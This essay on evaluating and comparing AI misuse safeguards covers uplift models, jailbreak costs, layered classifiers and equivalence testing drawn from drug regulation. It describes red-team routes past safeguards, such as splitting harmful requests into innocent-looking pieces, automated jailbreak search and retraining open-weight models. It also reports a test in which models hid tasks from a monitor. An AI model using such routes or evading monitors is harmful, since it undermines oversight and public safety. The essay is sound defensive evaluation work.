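Without any safeguard, uplift would be 0.215 successes a year. The one-off delay works better than doubling here because most misusers have only four weeks, which is too little time to get through it. But if everyone had 26 weeks, the one-off delay would leave an uplift of 0.41 and doubling would leave 0.26. A misuser with 16 weeks has the same chance of success under either safeguard. An evaluator worried about novices with a month to spare should therefore prefer the one-off delay. The professional attackers described in the European code may spend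 several months on an operation, so an evaluator concerned about them has a reason to prefer doubling.

The result also depends on whether people can fall back on working without the assistant. The paper's equations assume that everybody keeps trying to use it, so the one-off effort of evading the safeguards leaves people with four weeks no chance of success. That would reduce the assistant's uplift to 0.047, but only by counting on it to waste misusers' time. This may happen to some of them, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

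Evaluators can also use the model to compare safeguards with measures outside the AI system, such as hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks. If hardening halved the damage from each success, an unguarded assistant would cause as much harm as 0.129 successes do now, the same as the assistant with doubled time. The two measures would be equivalent in this example, but only hardening would help against people who don't use AI.

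The results change if the assistant attracts new misusers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) allows for this by calculating uplift as

N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, with and without AI. Suppose the doubling safeguard relies on identity checks that scare newcomers away, while the one-off safeguard doesn't. Just three extra attempts a year would raise the one-off safeguard's uplift from 0.059 to 0.090, slightly worse than doubling. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also lets AI change the number of capable attackers and how many attacks each completes in a year. It points out that an early step such as reconnaissance may never fail outright, but that AI can improve its quality and so make later steps more likely to succeed. Time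 alone doesn't capture that.

Clymer and colleagues warn developers to be cautious when a safety case is highly sensitive to the details of the uplift model. Rankings of safeguards can also be very sensitive to these details. In the toy comparison, which safeguard is better depends on the estimate of how long misusers will persist, and experts have seen few serious attempts on which to base that estimate.

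### When a safeguard suddenly fails

These calculations assume that the safeguards keep working. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak appears. In each run, novices start their attempts at random times, and the jailbreak appears on a chosen day. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. The average over many runs shows how quickly the risk rises afterward.

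It rises gradually because attempts that end soon after the jailbreak took place mostly while the safeguards still worked. This delay makes a one-month response fast enough in the paper's example. The month has to cover both noticing and fixing the problem, so the red team keeps working after release and searches the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks.

The time a developer has to respond depends on its safety margin. In the toy comparison, suppose the safeguard that doubles all time fails completely. Uplift starts at 0.086 successes a year, passes 0.12 after a little over two weeks and 0.15 after nearly five weeks, and eventually reaches 0.215. A developer that took a month to respond would stay just within a limit of 0.15 but would exceed a limit of 0.12.

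The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. That seems optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues also leave open what to do about harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

Two safeguards that take the same effort to evade today may differ in how likely they are to suddenly become easy to evade. Once somebody publishes a way past a classifier, the effort for every other misuser can fall to the time it takes to find and copy it. Identity checks are less likely to become easy for all misusers at once, because each one still needs an account.

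A government can restrict access to a model quickly if its safeguards collapse. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026. But according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials were improvising amid fears that people could get around the model's safeguards, rather than responding to a measured risk that had passed a previously agreed threshold.

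### Evasion costs in hours and dollars

AISI already reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time for requests about biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. On the older system, the experts could use a weakness that was already public.

In the uplift model's toy comparison, increasing the time needed to evade safeguards from 10 minutes to 7 hours would reduce uplift only from 0.215 to 0.210, assuming a 40-hour week and that the 7 hours are spent only once. AISI expects that novices would take far longer than its experts. If they took 40 times as long, they would need seven weeks, and uplift would fall to 0.071. The result therefore depends much more on the gap between experts and novices, which AISI doesn't quantify, than on the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours. AISI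 also cautions that an assistant's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The effort needed to evade a safeguard also depends on the harm, just as the same dose of ultraviolet light receives different credits for viruses and Cryptosporidium. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's team took about 5 hours to break one model for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who also co-wrote the safety case, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

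Human hours are also becoming a less meaningful measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. When software does the search, the human hours needed can fall sharply even though the safeguard hasn't changed. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that evading safeguards is getting easier relative to building and maintaining them.

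Effort can also be measured in money, which can cover both labor and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, uses this measure to compare four models from different developers. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. In July 2026, finding one that worked in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

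These prices are easier to compare than hours from separate tests because the same attacks were used on every model. But they assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools with little effort or skill, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The prices also leave out most of the uplift model's inputs, such as how much the answers would help. Clymer and colleagues' novice may have nearly $30,000, which would cover the $14,000 price as well as the $58 one.

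FAR.AI stresses that attackers who fail with one model will probably try another, so safety depends heavily on the least protected capable models people can reach. This affects the baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose a rival's unguarded assistant already raises a misuser's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points a week. The expected number of successes is then 0.172 a year before any new release. If the developers in the toy comparison now release their assistants, the one-off safeguard leaves an uplift of 0.002 and the doubling safeguard leaves none, because every misuser does at least as well with the rival's assistant. Both developers could truthfully report almost no uplift while the total risk was four times what it would be without AI. Against the no-assistant baseline that Clymer and colleagues specify, the uplift would be about 0.13 in either case, though most of it would come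 from the rival.

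## AI safeguards with no shared unit, and several safeguards together

An evaluator could compare two developers' safeguards by how much effort it takes to evade them if both developers ran the same tests. But each developer chooses its own tests and publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Few of the published figures measure the same thing, even though many look alike.

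### What developers report

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has classifiers that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement for the newest versions, from November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives detailed test results for the September version, Fable 5.1. SC Media reported on the launch of the June version, Fable 5, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reported on its return after the US government restricted it.

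OpenAI also combines several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers, and looks for misuse afterward. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers outside tests of OpenAI's November model.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests, classifiers off | 94.67% handled harmlessly by the bare model, 99.53% with the consumer app's instructions |
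| Fable 5.1 | Harmless requests, classifiers off | 0% refused by the bare model, 0.34% with the app's instructions |
| Fable 5.1 | 74 hours of expert attacks on the cyber safeguards | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks using 200 harmful or dual-use questions | 2 gave useful information |
| Fable 5 | Offensive cyber tasks, no attempt to evade | 100% blocked |
| Fable 5, after repair | One known jailbreak | Over 99% blocked |
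| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult requests | Safer answers and fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology requests about evading screening, all safeguards on | All refused |

An evaluator can compare the first two rows with the results for older Claude models in the same system card, because Anthropic uses the same questions for each. On harmful requests, the bare Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34 percent. Most of the gap comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name a dose but explained how to inject more safely. The classifiers were off in these tests, so the figures don't measure how well the classifiers work.

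The refusal figures also leave out the classifiers' mistakes. Without its classifiers, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 percent of harmless requests. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers blocked so much legitimate biology work that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent in August. The 0.01 percent figure therefore greatly understates how often honest users were refused or blocked.

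The two highest block rates were measured on different kinds of attempts. The 100 percent rate is for tasks that nobody tried to disguise, and the 99 percent rate is for a single jailbreak that Anthropic already knew about. Neither rate is a prediction of how often a new attack would succeed.

Red-team hours are also easy to misread. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 and found a handful of jailbreaks. If they found five, or one every 200 hours, testers working at the same rate would have a 69 percent chance of finding none in 74 hours, so finding none in 74 hours on Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of any improvement. Hours from bounty programs are also hard to interpret because the volunteers vary widely in skill. When Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers in February 2025, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels.

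Even the number of successful attacks depends on what counts as success. Trajectory Labs, the contractor that spent the 74 hours, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and excluded one because its policy allows what the model did. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked harmless individually. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only after a weaker AI model had supplied crucial parts. The count could be 11, 10, 4 or, if Fable 5.1 has to do everything by itself, zero. Anthropic emphasizes the zero, which is reasonable if the weaker model could have produced the exploits alone. Anthropic states that as an expectation, not a test result.

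Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that could settle some of these disagreements. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's level can change over time. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Two companies could use this scale to discuss a particular jailbreak, but a list of known jailbreaks doesn't show how hard it is to find the next one.

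The companies also define the dangers differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without added mitigations, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information into one category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Because no two of the companies use exactly the same level, one company's conclusion that its safeguards are good enough for a level can't be compared directly with another's.

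The best comparisons come from a single tester who attacks several models in the same way, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Anthropic has an automated attacker that can call the target model 400 times and, when blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation. The company changed the tasks and the grading for its September card, then reran the test on three older models. Its finding that Fable 5.1 resists this attacker about as well as Fable 5 therefore rests on a fair comparison, but September's scores can't be fairly compared with those in earlier cards.

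### A hosted model and a downloadable one

Some safeguards are so different that even one tester would struggle to compare them. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can add classifiers and identity checks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without them, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, "allows removal of most safeguards".

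A safeguard that keeps a model from learning dangerous information in the first place is harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt or found with a search tool.

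The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, but Black and colleagues reported in late 2025 that retraining it on 110 human viruses restored some of the missing ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Evo 2 is a very different kind of model, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that filtering lasts equally well in every model.

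Comparing Fable 5.1 with a filtered open-weight model would mean comparing 74 hours of expert attacks with 300 million tokens of retraining. Converting both to money is possible but misleading. Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is roughly nine hours on one modern AI chip, or perhaps $25 in rent. Collecting the text is harder, since it would fill more than 2,000 books. An attacker who already has the few documents that matter can skip the retraining and put them in the prompt. The evasion cost is the cost of the cheapest route, which for a filtered model depends heavily on what the attacker already has.

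The safeguards also affect honest users differently. A classifier sometimes blocks a vaccine researcher, but the developer can give that researcher access to a version with looser safeguards. A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including that researcher.

The developer of a hosted model can also repair it. After a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the model was available again by July 1. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

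Suppose each kind of safeguard has a 2 percent chance every month of failing because somebody publishes an easy way around it, and the hosted developer takes one month to fix it. Over five years, the hosted model would be exposed for an average of 1.2 months and the open-weight model for nearly 26. To be exposed for as little time as the hosted model, the open-weight model would need a monthly chance of failure of about 0.07 percent, which is 30 times lower.

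That calculation overstates the difference if better models soon make the old one irrelevant. It also leaves out theft. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can run it without the classifiers and identity checks, while a stolen copy of a filtered model still lacks the filtered-out knowledge. The ranking therefore depends on how long the model will matter and how well the hosted model's developer protects its weights, and red-team jailbreak tests don't measure either.

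### Lacking a capability or containing it

A safety case for the filtered model would be an inability case, which argues that the model can't give serious help even to someone who tries hard to get it. A safety case for Fable 5.1 has to argue that the model is dangerous but its safeguards contain the danger. Clymer and colleagues use the second kind of argument because, without safeguards, the assistant in their example gives real help with causing harm.

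An inability case fails after one convincing demonstration that the model can do the dangerous task, even if specialists needed weeks, extra training and tools to produce it. That demonstration doesn't refute a containment case, which doesn't assume the model lacks the capability. A containment case fails if someone finds a low-effort universal jailbreak, steals the weights, replaces banned accounts faster than expected, or exploits a weakness before the developer can fix it.

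The evidence has to match what an attacker could do. For an open-weight model, testers need to retrain it to be as dangerous as possible before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and found that the retrained versions still did worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, a hosted model it had already released. For a hosted model, testers need a version without safeguards, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

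Anthropic uses both arguments for Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it relies on safeguards against that danger. For novel weapons, it argues that the model can't yet replace the rare experts who would be needed. The second argument is getting harder to make. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it called that conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

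The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a test from the system card in which teams used the model to produce research reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but wants to know which score would have crossed it. Unless that score is fixed in advance, a developer can always find a remaining weakness and use it to argue that the model still lacks the capability.

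Inability cases can also depend on safeguards without appearing to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that might act against their developer's wishes, claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic tests this by having a model attempt a hidden task while another model monitors it. An older model, Mythos Preview, went undetected 15 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 went undetected 22 percent of the time with its step-by-step reasoning off and 13.9 percent with it on, against a stronger monitor. Anthropic considers the claim about as strong as before, partly because it now uses the stronger monitor. That may be right about the risk, but a better monitor doesn't make the model less able to hide things. If the monitor failed, this inability claim would also weaken.

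Anthropic combines the two arguments more openly for Fable 5.1. When the model's classifiers flag a cyber request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers caught the tasks in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes Fable 5.1 adds no cyber uplift beyond Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers catch. Someone who got past them would reach a model that, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser.

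### Three layers that each miss 10 percent

A developer might hope to make up for an imperfect classifier by adding other safeguards. Suppose a trained refusal, a classifier and an account monitor each miss 10 percent of harmful attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

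Engineers who design safety systems for factories and chemical plants distrust this multiplication, because one power cut or design error can disable several devices at once. They often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each device's failures has a shared cause that disables all the devices together. Each of the three AI safeguards misses 10 percent of attempts, so if β is 10 percent, all three fail from a shared cause in 1 percent of attempts. Each also misses 9 percent of attempts for reasons of its own, and all three do so at once in 0.09³, or 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, more than ten times the figure for independent safeguards. On the log scale used for drinking water, the combined reduction falls from 3 logs to slightly less than 2.

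| Design | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, β = 10% | 1.07% |
| Four layers, β = 10% | 1.01% |
| Three layers, β = 5% | 0.59% |

Adding a fourth layer with the same shared weakness barely reduces failures, while halving β nearly halves them. A developer who can fund only one improvement should therefore usually make the existing layers less alike.

The main international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score factors such as how well the devices are separated and how much their technologies differ, and for sensors the result is normally between 1 and 10 percent. Those values may be far too low for AI safeguards because an attacker, unlike a power cut, searches for the shared weakness and then uses it every time. Researchers have found that layered AI safeguards can fail together.

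Multiplying miss rates is also wrong if a later layer receives only what an earlier one passes to it. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards begin with a probe that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. It sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. The second classifier never examines what the probe missed. If each missed 10 percent independently, together they would miss 19 percent, not 1 percent as multiplying would suggest. This design still makes sense because it saves computing and lets the developer set the probe to flag conversations generously. But an evaluator has to know how the layers are connected before combining their miss rates.

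### Evidence that layers are independent

A safety case that multiplies miss rates should show how the layers perform on the same attacks, both separately and together. Suppose each of three layers misses 1,000 attacks out of 10,000. If their misses were independent, about 10 attacks would get past all three. If 107 get through, the layers share a weakness. Small tests can't rule out a shared weakness, because a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of such attacks get past all three layers. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack tested. OpenAI similarly cautions about its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

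Testing each layer alone can reveal problems that a test of the whole system would miss. SecureBio tried its screening-evasion requests on an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers off. The model rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused, so a tester who saw only those variants would have given a perfect score to a system with one layer that barely worked. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

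The developer should also explain why the layers would fail for different reasons. Two layers that check the same text are likely to miss the same attacks. The testers who split their attacks on Fable 5.1 into separate requests got past both the model's refusals and the classifiers, because each request seemed innocent. A monitor that connects a user's conversations over several weeks might have detected the attacks, though a misuser could respond by spreading the requests across several accounts.

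Layers trained on the same data may also fail together. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer adds each newly discovered jailbreak to the training data of both the assistant and its classifiers. This repairs both layers quickly, but an attack missing from that data may be unfamiliar to both. The developer could leave some types of attack out of one layer's training, then check whether that layer catches attacks that the other misses. The developer should also show what happens when a classifier crashes or responds too slowly, since an outage that disables several layers is the kind of failure the beta-factor model describes.

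Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to estimate how much the layers have in common. Their epsilons add up to a valid limit on total privacy loss, even if the attacker chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. The proof requires independent noise, which a programmer can provide by drawing new random numbers for every release. If an agency instead published the number of renters in a town with and without one woman's record, and added the same noise to both counts, subtracting one from the other would reveal whether she rents.

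AI developers can't make safeguards fail independently by drawing random numbers, because the failures of a trained model and a trained classifier depend on what each has learned. Without evidence about how the safeguards fail together, an evaluator can conclude only that the combined layers miss no more attacks than the best layer alone, since an attack has to get past every layer. If three layers each miss 10 percent of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past all of them could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent.

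## Deciding whether the difference is small enough

Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks on its old safeguard and 100 on a cheaper new one, and the old one fails five times and the new one ten. A standard statistical test finds no significant difference, because chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. But the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from the new safeguard failing 2 percentage points less often to 12 points more often. The developer would therefore be wrong to report that the two are equivalent, because 100 attacks on each are too few to tell.

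Drug companies can run into the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes a trial comparing a new drug, ximelagatran, with the blood thinner warfarin. The rate of strokes and related clots was 1.39 times as high on ximelagatran as on warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. But earlier trials suggested that untreated patients would have at least 1.9 times the rate of those on warfarin. Because the interval extends above 1.9, the trial couldn't rule out that ximelagatran had no effect.

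The opposite mistake is also possible, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected over 60,000 scored answers to see whether AI models do worse on safety benchmarks inside "scaffolds", software that makes a model work in steps or alongside copies of itself. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the overall score by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered beforehand.

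### Tests that assume a difference

To show equivalence, an evaluator has to assume that the two methods differ too much, then look for evidence against that assumption. The standard procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 and the FDA recommended for generic drugs in 1992.

American law counts a generic drug as equivalent if its absorption does "not show a significant difference" from the original's, as quoted in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). Taken literally, this standard would be easier to meet with a small, sloppy study. FDA instead usually has volunteers take both products at different times and compares the amounts that reach their blood. One statistical test must reject the possibility that the generic delivers 80 percent or less of the original's amount,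 and a second must reject the possibility that it delivers 125 percent or more. Each test allows a 5 percent chance of error, so passing both is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely between 80 and 125 percent. The upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one (1/0.8 = 1.25). FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that FDA made final in May 2026, attributes the limits to clinical judgment.

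The whole interval has to fit within the limits, not just the estimate, so this rule doesn't let generics be 20 percent weaker. If the interval extends about 10 percent either side of the estimate, the estimate itself must be between 88 and 114 percent. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, FDA also compares how much each product's absorption varies within the same person, because two products with equal averages can differ in how reliably they deliver the dose.

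Evaluators of safeguards usually need only the non-inferiority test, which shows that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, because a safeguard that works better than the old one is acceptable. FDA illustrates the test with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Giving some patients a placebo would have been unethical, because an older drug, streptokinase, already saved lives. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval starting at 2.1. FDA cautiously took 2.1 points as the drug's whole effect and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that, which set the margin at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's. This result showed that reteplase worked, though not that it worked as well as streptokinase, and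 FDA approved it.

### Choosing the margin

Requiring a new safeguard to keep half of the old one's effect can be far too lenient. Suppose 60 percent of attacks succeed without a safeguard and 5 percent succeed with the old one. The old safeguard's effect is 55 percentage points, so a new one could lose 27.5 points, let through almost a third of attacks, and still pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the same point about drugs, that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

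Working backward from the harm is a better way to set the margin. If a developer's risk model reaches its threshold when the safeguard fails 8 percent of the time, a margin of 2 points above the old safeguard's 5 percent failure rate leaves a little room for errors in the model. The same margin would be far too large if the old safeguard failed only 0.5 percent of the time, because it would allow five times as many failures.

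Regulators disagree about how far practical concerns should affect the margin. FDA says drug makers often preserve only half of the old effect, partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. The European draft says that where no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, companies should admit this instead of defining an "arbitrary achievable margin". FDA also accepts a wider margin for a drug with other advantages, such as fewer side effects. The European draft doesn't let a company use expected advantages to widen the margin. The company has to demonstrate them, and the regulator can then weigh them against any lost benefit. The European approach seems better for AI safeguards. A classifier that blocks fewer honest users may well be worth a small loss of protection, but whoever decides that should be able to see how large the loss is.

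The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, which AI researchers often fail to do. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that an AI model performed as well after being shrunk to cut its running costs, and none stated a margin in advance.

Some researchers report the smallest margin their data would support instead of choosing one, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) shows how to control the error rate when the data determine the margin. Reporting the smallest supported margin is a good way to present results, but somebody still has to decide whether that margin is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats such figures as limits on the size of a difference, not as proof of equivalence.

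The evaluator also has to choose the error rates. At the usual settings, a new safeguard that is worse than the old one by exactly the margin has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the public bears that mistake. A new safeguard that is as good as the old one has a 20 percent chance of failing, which hurts its developer. Those settings make sense for a generic drug, but a 5 percent chance of wrong approval may be too high where the mistake could kill thousands of people.

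### How many trials it takes

The simplest case is a safeguard that never fails in testing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on p, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail and about 47,000 if one does.

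Comparing two safeguards takes more trials than most people expect. The number needed for each safeguard is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − d)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, m is the margin and d is how much worse the new safeguard really is. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent error rate and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance (called power) that an equally good safeguard passes. In the table, the old safeguard fails 5 percent of the time.

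| Margin | New safeguard's true failure rate | Chance of passing a safeguard at the margin | Trials of each safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 5% | 1,470 |
| 2 points | 5% | 2.5% | 1,860 |
| 1 point | 5% | 5% | 5,870 |
| 2 points | 6% | 5% | 6,420 |

The last row shows that a slightly worse safeguard needs over four times as many trials, even though it is well within the margin.

Trying the same attacks on both safeguards can reduce the number of attacks needed. That number then depends on how often the safeguards disagree, meaning that one stops an attack and the other doesn't. If they disagree on 4 percent of attacks, about 620 attacks are enough. Singh uses this method to calculate how many questions are needed to test a compressed model, but applies the formula to two-sided equivalence tests. In those tests, a truly equivalent model has only about a 60 percent chance of passing,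 instead of the stated 80, because it has a 20 percent chance of failing on each side. Raising the chance of passing to 80 percent takes nearly 40 percent more questions.

### Five approvals in a row

Suppose a developer replaces its safeguard five times, and each version's failure rate is within 2 percentage points of the one before. Every comparison would be correct, but the failure rate could triple from 5 percent to 15 percent. Medical researchers call this "biocreep". *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

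The full 10-point drift is unlikely if the developer tests honestly. A safeguard that is really 2 points worse passes only 5 percent of the time, and one that is 1 point worse passes the 1,470-trial test about a third of the time. But a developer who tests 20 variants, each 2 points worse, has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators should therefore ask for every result, as the FDA does when it requires generic drug makers to submit failed studies.

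Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 real non-inferiority trials, assuming that 69 percent of new treatments are at least slightly worse than the old ones. In the typical trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, and "worse" includes differences too small to matter, but it suggests that many margins are so wide that they filter out few of the worse treatments.

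The usual remedy is to keep comparing with the original. The FDA chooses the product that generics must match, normally the original brand, so that errors don't accumulate from one generic to the next. For new drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins partly on the older drug's placebo trials.

Comparing a new safeguard with the original is harder in AI because attacks improve. A classifier that missed 5 percent of attacks two years ago might miss 30 percent today, and a new one within 2 percentage points of that would also miss too many. The evaluator should therefore rerun the original safeguard against current attacks and also require the new one to meet a fixed limit on total risk.

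### When the tests mislead

These calculations assume that test attacks are a random sample of real ones, but real attackers search for weaknesses. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 defeats a safeguard every time. A test with 300 random disguises has a 97 percent chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed at every attempt. Running 30,000 variations on the same few prompts doesn't help much, because they are not independent. The evaluator should add a stress test in which equally skilled testers get the same time and tools to break each safeguard. The result compares the effort needed to break each one, and the evaluator should not convert it into a failure rate.

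A test can also be too weak to detect a bad safeguard. If a lazy red team fails to break either of two safeguards, both look equally good. The FDA warns in its regulations that similar results can mean "both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". Running a trial sloppily usually makes it harder to show that a new drug is better, but it can make non-inferiority easier to show. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

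Drug researchers check that a trial can detect a difference between treatments by giving a third group a placebo, where that is ethical. AI evaluators can do the same more easily, by including a version with no safeguard and one with a deliberately weakened safeguard. If the testers can't break the weakened version, their results for the others mean little. The scoring must also be the same for every version. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting answers raised one model's score on a math test from 23 to 57 percent.

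Averages can hide large changes in opposite directions. Singh describes two compressed versions of a model. Their scores on 1,000 math questions differed by only 0.58 points, but on nearly 18 percent of the questions one was right and the other wrong. Gringras found that one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better on the same questions. A safeguard could improve in English and get worse in Swahili while its average stayed the same.

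The remedy is to require the new safeguard to meet the margin in every important group, including the most exposed, but this takes many more trials. With ten groups and 1,470 trials of each safeguard per group, a new safeguard that is truly as good in every group would pass all ten tests only 11 percent of the time. Raising that chance back to 80 percent takes about 3,200 trials of each safeguard per group, or 64,000 in total. The evaluator should therefore choose a few groups beforehand. If the results look bad in an unexpected group, new trials of that group can show whether they were due to chance.

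Failure rates also count all failures equally, so they are a poor guide to rare disasters. In the earlier example, there are five serious attempts a year, each success causes 10,000 deaths, and the limit is 100 added deaths a year. The evaluator should estimate deaths from the upper limit on the failure rate, not the observed rate of zero. Even if each attacker tried only once, 300 trials without a failure would not rule out 500 deaths a year, assuming that everyone who got past the safeguard succeeded. Showing that the safeguard meets the limit would take about 1,500 such trials, and many more if attackers can keep trying. When enough trials are impossible, the evaluator needs something else, such as a proven limit like epsilon or a separate measure that reduces the damage.

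### Writing the verdict

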